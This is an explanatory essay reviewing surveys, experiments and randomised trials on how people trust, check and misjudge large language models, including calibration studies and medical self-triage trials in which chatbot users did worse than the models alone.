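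People can trust AI's technical ability while doubting its safety and its effect on society. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 54% were wary about trusting AI. Respondents trusted its technical ability to give helpful output more than its safety, security and effect on society. Pew's data show a similar split among younger adults. Adults under 50 use ChatGPT about twice as much as older adults, yet *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that people under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves.

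Politics can also change how much people trust AI to act in the public interest, without any obvious link to its accuracy. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Both parties' supporters have access to the same chatbots, so a change in the quality of the answers probably doesn't explain the reversal.

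Distrust is still common when pollsters ask specifically about AI's answers. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, while 21% think they can trust it most or almost all of the time. Yet 51% use AI for research, a contrast that Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called "striking". People can reasonably distrust a chatbot and still use it for research, though, if they treat it as a source of leads and confirm what matters.

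These replies can't settle whether people overrate LLMs, though they might seem to show that people don't. Suppose two people both say they trust a chatbot "some of the time", but one uses a model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong and the other uses a model that gets one in three wrong. The first may be too suspicious and the second too trusting. Telling the two apart requires a measure of the model's accuracy, which these polls lack but experiments can provide.

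### How often people say they check

In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check generative AI's results. The study was published in September 2026, but the replies concern the models of spring 2025. Of 890 usable replies, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check and 28% who answered yes without saying how often. Another 24% said they check rarely or never.

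A quarter of the respondents mentioned comparing results with other sources, such as a search engine, a website or a human expert. Others read the answer over for relevance, tone or grammar, which would not expose a well-written falsehood. Eleven percent check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this last approach fails when errors are hard to spot, as many of the legal research tools' errors were.

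People who don't check AI's answers often gave sensible reasons. Some use AI only for entertainment or other things that don't matter much. Some checked at first but stopped after the answers kept turning out well. One wrote that they were "using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Checking may also be hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll from July and August 2026, only 20% of Americans said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

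Respondents disliked general warnings that AI can make mistakes and preferred direct advice to double-check. Several wanted to know how often the tools are wrong and on which subjects. Without that information, users can't easily decide which answers to check.

All of this is self-reported. Someone who remembers looking up one surprising claim may honestly report that they check, even if they accepted fifty unsurprising ones that week. Checking is also the respectable answer, so the 75% is more likely to be too high than too low.

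### Where the 66% figure comes from

The most quoted statistic on checking LLM outputs comes from a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites that study for the finding that "66% of employees rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy", and later describes the same 66% as employees who "trust LLM outputs without checking them".

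Gillespie and colleagues asked a narrower question. They asked employees who use AI how often they had done various things at work, including "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". For that item, 34% said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% figure counts everyone who did not say never, including someone who once pasted an AI-written sentence into an email without thinking about it.

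Ryser and colleagues turned something employees had done at least once into something they generally do. They also replaced "AI" with "LLM", which matters less because most of these employees used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. The original study's country summaries also reworded the item, as relying on output "without evaluating its accuracy". The figure is 57% in the summary for Australia (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) and 78% in the summary for China (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), so the global average also hides large differences between countries.

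The 66% is consistent with the 75% in the study by Kelley and colleagues because the same person can belong to both groups. For example, an accountant might check every figure a chatbot produces but not the cover letters it writes. The numbers are lower when people are asked whether they check regularly rather than "at least sometimes". Gillespie and colleagues found that only about half of employees regularly engage critically with AI, for instance by verifying its output. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 index from the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content.

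Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may have under-reported careless use even in an anonymous survey. The share who rely on unevaluated output at least sometimes may therefore be higher than the reported 42%, which is a better figure to quote than 66%. It still doesn't show that 42% were over-reliant, because nobody checked whether the output was wrong, though 56% of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so the figures describe work with the tools of that time.

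### Do people judge AI by old or free versions?

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, made the contrary case in April 2026, describing a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability" in a post on X. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported his view that many people judge AI by an encounter with the free version of ChatGPT, laughing at its blunders without seeing what paying users do with the newest agents. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while the company's top paid coding agent works for an hour and coherently restructures an entire code base.

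Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, adds that users have no obvious way to know this. People expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. But in April 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, so people who tested ChatGPT by voice were testing technology about two years old.

Karpathy gives two reasons why the gap is widest in technical work. Developers can train a model on programming by automatically checking whether its code passes tests, whereas essay quality is much harder to score. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so AI companies put more people on it. But if progress has been slower in writing and advice, someone who uses a chatbot only for those things may judge it fairly for their own purposes and be wrong only about what AI can do in other areas.

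Good evidence supports the premise that most people use free versions. In February 2026 the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that at least 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay. He also wrote that OpenAI wanted advertising revenue partly to give those users its most powerful models, which suggests that they didn't yet have them. Employers only partly make up for this lack of access. In a spring 2026 poll, Ipsos (2026) found that among 373 Americans who had used AI for work, 33% used a service from their employer, while 50% used their own subscription or none.

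It is harder to show that free or outdated versions cause people to underestimate AI. Quinnipiac's trust figures had barely changed since April 2025, although models improved greatly in that year. Karpathy would predict this if most people had stopped updating their opinions. But the question was about trusting information, and agents' reliability rose much more slowly than their accuracy, so people may have been right not to change their minds. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees' trust in AI at work fell between 2022 and 2024 as more of them used it, and suggest that experience with hallucinations had made expectations more realistic. If so, those expectations were realistic for the models of 2024, and some people may still hold them.

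In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it makes frequent mistakes, compared with people who were not familiar with it. Users and non-users were about equally likely to say so, after adjusting for their attitudes to AI, although non-users trusted its results least. These findings count against a simple version of the argument, in which people who know AI better see fewer faults in it. Heavy users of the newest agents might answer differently, and there were far fewer of them in May 2025.

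A proper test would record which model each person last used and when, ask them to predict how that model and the best current one would do on particular tasks, and then run both models on those tasks. The same person might well overestimate one and underestimate the other, trusting a free chatbot's medical advice too much while assuming that no AI could restructure a code base.

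## Experiments on how people judge a model's accuracy

In a typical experiment, participants read an LLM's answers and estimate, as a percentage, how likely each one is to be correct. The researchers then compare these estimates with how often the answers were correct.

### Calibration error and discrimination

Researchers usually measure the gap with expected calibration error. They group the judgments by stated confidence, find the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. The error is the sum over all groups of (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *a*|, where *n* is the number of judgments in the group, *N* is the total number, *c* is the group's average confidence and *a* is the share of its answers that were correct.

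Suppose a woman judges 100 answers from a chatbot.

| Her stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points too high |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | none |
| 30% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 20 points too low |

Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. On average she put the chatbot's accuracy at 69%, and it got 63% right, so she overestimated it by only six points. Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so researchers have to report the direction separately.

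A person can be well calibrated and still not know which answers to check. If the woman in the example had said 63% every time, her calibration error would have been zero, but she would have had no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The woman scores 0.59.

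### Confidence in the answers of three models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people in the United States judge 40 answers each. Some saw answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others saw GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions. Each answer came with an explanation written by the model.

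The researchers also recorded each model's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. Chatbots don't normally display this number, and the participants did not see it. The first two rows for each measure below compare the models' confidence with that of the 122 people who read ordinary explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
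| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

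People's calibration error on the multiple-choice questions came mainly from overconfidence. On trivia, people were nearly as well calibrated as the model. With all three models, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The size of the overestimate probably doesn't carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, so an unusually large share were questions the models often got wrong. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A participant who correctly believed that it gets 85% of trivia questions right would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a person who expects too much on average can still rate doubtful answers below good ones.

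Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length. Long ones were about 100 words, short ones about 25 or 35, and the briefest gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Human raters tend to prefer detailed answers, so models trained on their ratings may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be. If so, users' misplaced trust comes partly from how the model was trained.

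### Wording that expresses uncertainty

The same 179 people saw explanations in which the model was told to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its real confidence. They trusted the hesitant answers less.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's real confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above 75%. Matched wording removed about 70% of the difference in calibration error between people and the model for GPT-3.5, and about half for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, people ended up better calibrated than the model.

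These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, still lower than 0.264. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also works only as well as that confidence matches the model's accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested current commercial models and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A chatbot that put such confidence into words would still lead people to trust it too much on hard questions.

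Better calibration did not lead to better answers either. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer before giving their own, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them see which answers were doubtful, but most did not know the subject well enough to find a better one. Outside an experiment, a warning would be more useful, since people could look the answer up or ask someone.

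### Judging a model by one answer

Most users try a model on a few questions and guess how it will do on others. We do the same with people. If someone can solve college physics problems, they can almost certainly do elementary maths, but their physics tells us nothing about their knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, proposed that people judge LLMs similarly, and called the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. The inferences go wrong when a model's strengths don't occur together the way a person's would.

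The researchers asked people how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would lead people to do so. Its predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

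Some of the inferences were reasonable but mistaken. After seeing an LLM answer an economics question that required a calculation, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama 2 70B, which got the economics question right, got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how a more capable model can do worse in practice. Model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tries both, correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that B can do all three. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives A the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user gives B all 300 and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, B scores 150 and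 A scores 100. If a wrong answer loses ten points, B scores −800 and A still scores 100.

The researchers tested eight real models for this effect. They scored each model on how well people's expectations matched its answers, and varied how much wrong answers counted. For a user who needs only a 50% chance of a right answer, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who needs 99%, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored best, at 0.392.

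The study gives good evidence that users can be misled in this way, but its evidence that GPT-4 misled them more than smaller models did is weak. At the 99% level, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The expectations also came from BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. The study did not ask participants to judge a person from the same answers, so the comparison with people is untested.

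### Overestimating one's own score with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study led by Aalto University in Finland. In the study, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per question. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right, but they had got 13.0.

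ChatGPT helped participants, since the 3,543 people who took the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged only 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it, but participants guessed that it would have solved about 18 questions by itself. They overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated themselves, so they may have mostly misjudged the tool. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and that they often pasted the question in and accepted the reply.

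A second study had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without, and offered them a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people using ChatGPT still overestimated their scores, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the error. Both studies made the ChatGPT users use it on every question, and people who choose when to use it may judge their results better.

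The researchers also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. They report that it disappeared among ChatGPT users, based on a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from differences in self-knowledge. In the raw figures from the first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated the most, by 4.5 questions compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. This could happen just because nearly everyone guessed a similar, high number.

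The finding about AI literacy got a lot of attention, but it is weaker than the statement by Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". In the first study, technical understanding of AI correlated with overestimation at 0.21, which means it accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The other two parts of the literacy scale, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant correlation with overestimation. Participants also rated their own literacy, so the scale may partly measure how highly people think of themselves.

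Using AI does not always lead people to overestimate their scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, some after working with an AI assistant. All five groups underestimated their scores on average. People who had used the assistant without any extra feedback or rewards guessed 0.53 questions too low, and people who had not used AI guessed 0.93 too low. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

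### What people do after seeing errors

What people say about a tool may differ from how they use it. A Microsoft Research experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured reliance with money. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts, and arranged for one, three or five to fail. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some groups and on the most complex for others.

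Participants then wrote their own prompts for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them. A successful diagram earned $0.50. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who doesn't mind risk and expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration should bid $0.50 times that success rate.

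| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid implied by the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration (a record of their hypotheses made before collecting data). But the average bid fell by only $0.06, while the success rates would justify a fall of $0.20. All three averages were also below the bid implied by the success rate, so if anything people relied on the tool too little. These results call for caution because ten attempts is a small sample, some people dislike gambling, and participants may have doubted their own ability to write a prompt that worked.

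The researchers had also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because a person who failed at something simple would alarm us. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unplanned, exploratory analysis suggested an effect among people who rarely or never follow news and other content about AI. Participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, but ordinary users have to notice errors themselves, which the people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did badly.

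### Expected and actual time savings

People can also misjudge how much time an LLM saves, as professional developers did in a trial of coding tools. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and other people did the tasks.

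People accurately predicted how long they would take working alone (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual). With a chatbot, they expected to take 43 seconds but took 86. They expected the chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds and not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, they were 10 seconds slower with the chatbot. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, even though many people copied it from the instructions.

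People also chose the chatbot more often than others said they would. In one study, 33% of responses in the prediction group favoured using it, but people who had the choice used it on 47% of tasks. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

Experience with a chatbot made people worse at judging when to use it, at least within one session. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with the chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to believe that it was faster. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to enthusiasts having used it first. The study didn't cover months of use or longer tasks, where an LLM could save more time.

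### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The experiments on accuracy used models that are old by late-2026 standards. Vafa and colleagues tested models from 2023, Steyvers and colleagues used nothing newer than GPT-4o mini, and the first Aalto study used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Microsoft experiment's results depend less on the model, because the researchers decided which attempts would fail.

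If people's expectations stay the same as models improve, an overestimate could become an underestimate. Participants in the Aalto study expected ChatGPT to get about 18 of the 20 questions right. In 2024 it got about 14, but 18 would be an underestimate for a model that gets all 20 right. Among the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, people were best calibrated about the newest, although the researchers also used a different kind of question for that model.

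Poor discrimination seems more likely to last. People scored about 0.6 with all three models, on both kinds of question. A more accurate model leaves them fewer mistakes to find, but a mistake can still come with a fluent explanation, and someone who doesn't know the subject has little else to judge it by. Users may also give a better model harder work, and could then see errors as often as before.

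Newer models may save more time on long tasks, but Yu and colleagues' result for short tasks depends mostly on the time it takes to type into a chat window. A better model wouldn't have helped much with a sum that takes longer to type than to work out.

### Are novices worse judges than experienced users?

A person can be new to a subject or new to AI. Steyvers and colleagues examined subject knowledge by comparing people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right by themselves with people who expected to get fewer right. The two groups had almost identical calibration errors when judging GPT-3.5, at 0.289 and 0.292. But the participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, and few were specialists. A physicist judging answers about physics might do much better.

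The evidence doesn't show that AI novices are worse at these judgments. In the Aalto study, people who claimed more technical knowledge overestimated their scores slightly more, and in the study by Yu and colleagues, a little practice with a chatbot strengthened the illusion that it saved time. However, *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes from earlier research that quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially if they are novices. None of the experiments described here compared beginners with people who had used LLMs heavily for years.

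Novices seem more willing to use AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean they overrate it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests instead of self-ratings in six of their seven studies. Among 234 students, those with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot help write their assignments. Few people expect this. When the researchers asked 36 insurance executives which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

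In another of these studies, with 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it was less capable and feared it more. Tully and colleagues attribute this to people finding AI more magical when they don't understand how it could do something like write a poem. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. The studies show that a beginner who eagerly hands work to a chatbot may have a lower opinion of its abilities than an expert who declines to. They did not compare anyone's beliefs with a model's accuracy, so they can't show who was better calibrated.

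## Randomised trials that give people a capable model

A person using an LLM for a real problem has to describe the problem, judge the reply, notice what it leaves out, and decide what to do. Researchers can measure this whole process with a randomised trial, in which they assign people by chance to work with or without an LLM and then compare the results.

### Medical self-assessment with and without a chatbot

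A trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute is the most direct test of whether users' lack of skill explains bad results. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home, decide what kind of care they needed, and name the conditions that might explain their symptoms (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

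Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance). Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

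The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person did up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same two questions.

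| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Best course of action** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

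People without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so they succeeded at most about 48% of the time. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and when they were wrong, they usually underestimated how urgent the problem was.

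### Where the correct answers went missing

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with participants than when tested directly. Participants then named one in their answers at least 31 points less often than GPT-4o did in the conversations. So in nearly half or more of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, the participant failed to name one.

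The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what went wrong during the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. One person with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

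The participant was a cause of that mistake, since Command R+ usually named a relevant condition when it had the whole text. But knowing that the position of a pain matters is medical knowledge, not skill with AI, and people ask a chatbot about their symptoms because they lack that knowledge. Doctors don't expect their patients to have it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague complaint and a usable description of the case, and points out that doctors close this gap by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66.

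The models also made mistakes that users could not have prevented by being more careful. Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages and got opposite advice. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star, says both people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider taking painkillers.

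A sudden onset matters for diagnosis, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat the two messages differently. But the symptoms both people mentioned can indicate meningitis, which is on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the advice to rest was dangerous even without the extra detail. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache started.

In two of the 30 transcripts, the model's first reply was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. In another conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

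The models' suggestions also explain part of the loss between the conversation and the final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. People in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were similarly poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A participant who ignored a correct suggestion made a mistake, but the model had given them mostly wrong suggestions and little help in choosing among them.

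The scoring may explain some of the gap between the models and the participants. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, which favoured longer lists, and participants wrote short ones. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better, because the researchers scored everyone's answers the same way.

### How much could a perfect user have gained?

In the trial, the models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time on average. If every participant had given the model the full scenario and followed its advice, the success rate would have risen from about 43% to about 56%. The other 44% of answers would still have been wrong because the models were wrong. By this rough estimate, users' lack of skill accounts for a minority of the errors in choosing a course of action. That choice matters most to a patient, because someone who can't name gallstones but goes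 to the right place for treatment will probably be fine.

By the same calculation, most of the errors in naming the condition came from the interaction between users and models, because the models alone were right in 94.9% of cases. Quoting only that figure as proof that the technology works and the users failed would be a mistake.

According to The Star, mistakes appeared to result from "user error" about half the time. That figure seems to come from the 16 of the 30 transcripts in which the user's first message was incomplete. The researchers counted messages that lacked information, not wrong answers caused by the missing information. With so small a sample, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

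The researchers have described the fault in several ways. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". Andrew Bean, the lead author, said in the *New York Times* report that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Bean and colleagues write in their web summary that chatbots "make terrible doctors" and that people are better off without them. The results support that advice for identifying a condition, but people chose what to do about equally well with and without a chatbot.

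### Taking the conversation out of users' hands

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial in which participants didn't have to write the prompt. The researchers gave 600 people a description of symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem themselves. The researchers then showed each person advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a conventional symptom-checking app, and asked again. They had obtained the advice in advance by pasting the whole description into ChatGPT with a standard question and by entering the symptoms in Ada.

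Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, the share went from 54.8% to 54.2%. Poor prompting by participants can't explain why ChatGPT's advice didn't help. The case descriptions came from real patients deciding whether to seek care and may have lacked details a doctor would want, but Ada's advice was based on the same cases.

The team also interviewed 24 people who had used one of the two systems, and some said that too much information had overwhelmed them. Ada is designed for this task and had given correct advice on 19 of the 27 cases. The trial took place in March 2024, so it is weak evidence of how today's ChatGPT would compare.

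Better communication is of limited use if the advice is unreliable. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that LLMs chose the right level of care in 57.8–76.0% of cases and people without medical training did so in 47.3–62.4%. The ranges overlap, so a person who followed an LLM's advice exactly might gain a lot or nothing. For symptom-checking apps the range was 11.5–90.0%, so Ada's success can't be generalised to other apps.

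### Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the results

Developers usually test a medical model on exam questions before releasing it. Bean and colleagues checked whether such testing would have revealed the problems in their trial. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's score on a topic with how people using that model did on the matching scenario.

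The models usually scored above 60% on the exam questions, roughly the pass mark for a human, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer could not have predicted those results by subtracting a fixed amount from each score. An exam question includes the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas the participants had to work out which facts to mention.

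Another common method is to have an LLM play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act like someone without medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. They also chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases.

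The simulated patients were much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either all ten times or never, while real people given the same scenario varied. Scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be hard for real ones, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

GPT-4o writes fluently and had the full scenario when it simulated a patient, yet it did much worse than the models did when they received the text directly. Part of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from passing information through a conversation, whoever writes the messages. The researchers had told GPT-4o to keep its messages short and simple, which may have caused it to leave things out.

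### Do newer models close the gap?

Participants in the Oxford trial used the models between August and October 2024. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it has since retired the version of GPT-4o in the trial, that its newer models make far fewer mistakes on health questions, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Newer models could be much better at choosing the course of action, which GPT-4o got wrong about a third of the time even with the full text. GPT-4o alone already named conditions correctly close to 95% of the time, so almost all further improvement in users' results on that task would have to come from better conversations with the model.

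Tests of newer models without human users show how much the format can matter. An earlier study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the study made the chatbot pick one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. They compared that format with messages written as a patient might write them, using GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models, and concluded that the format had caused the failures. The exam format made models look worse here, whereas in the Oxford trial an exam format made them look better than they were in use. But researchers wrote the patients' messages, so the comparison can't show whether real patients would do better with these models than people did with GPT-4o.

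*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, changed only the chatbot's behaviour. It recruited 13,917 people with symptoms through Google's Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned each person to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these followed the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history, and two chose their own questions.

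All four interviewing agents were significantly more accurate than the one that left the user in charge, by about 28% on average. The two agents with standard questions included the correct diagnosis in their top five suggestions 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because users were assigned at random, those using each of the five agents had the same skill on average. Many of the incomplete descriptions that look like user error in the Oxford transcripts may therefore be avoidable without training users.

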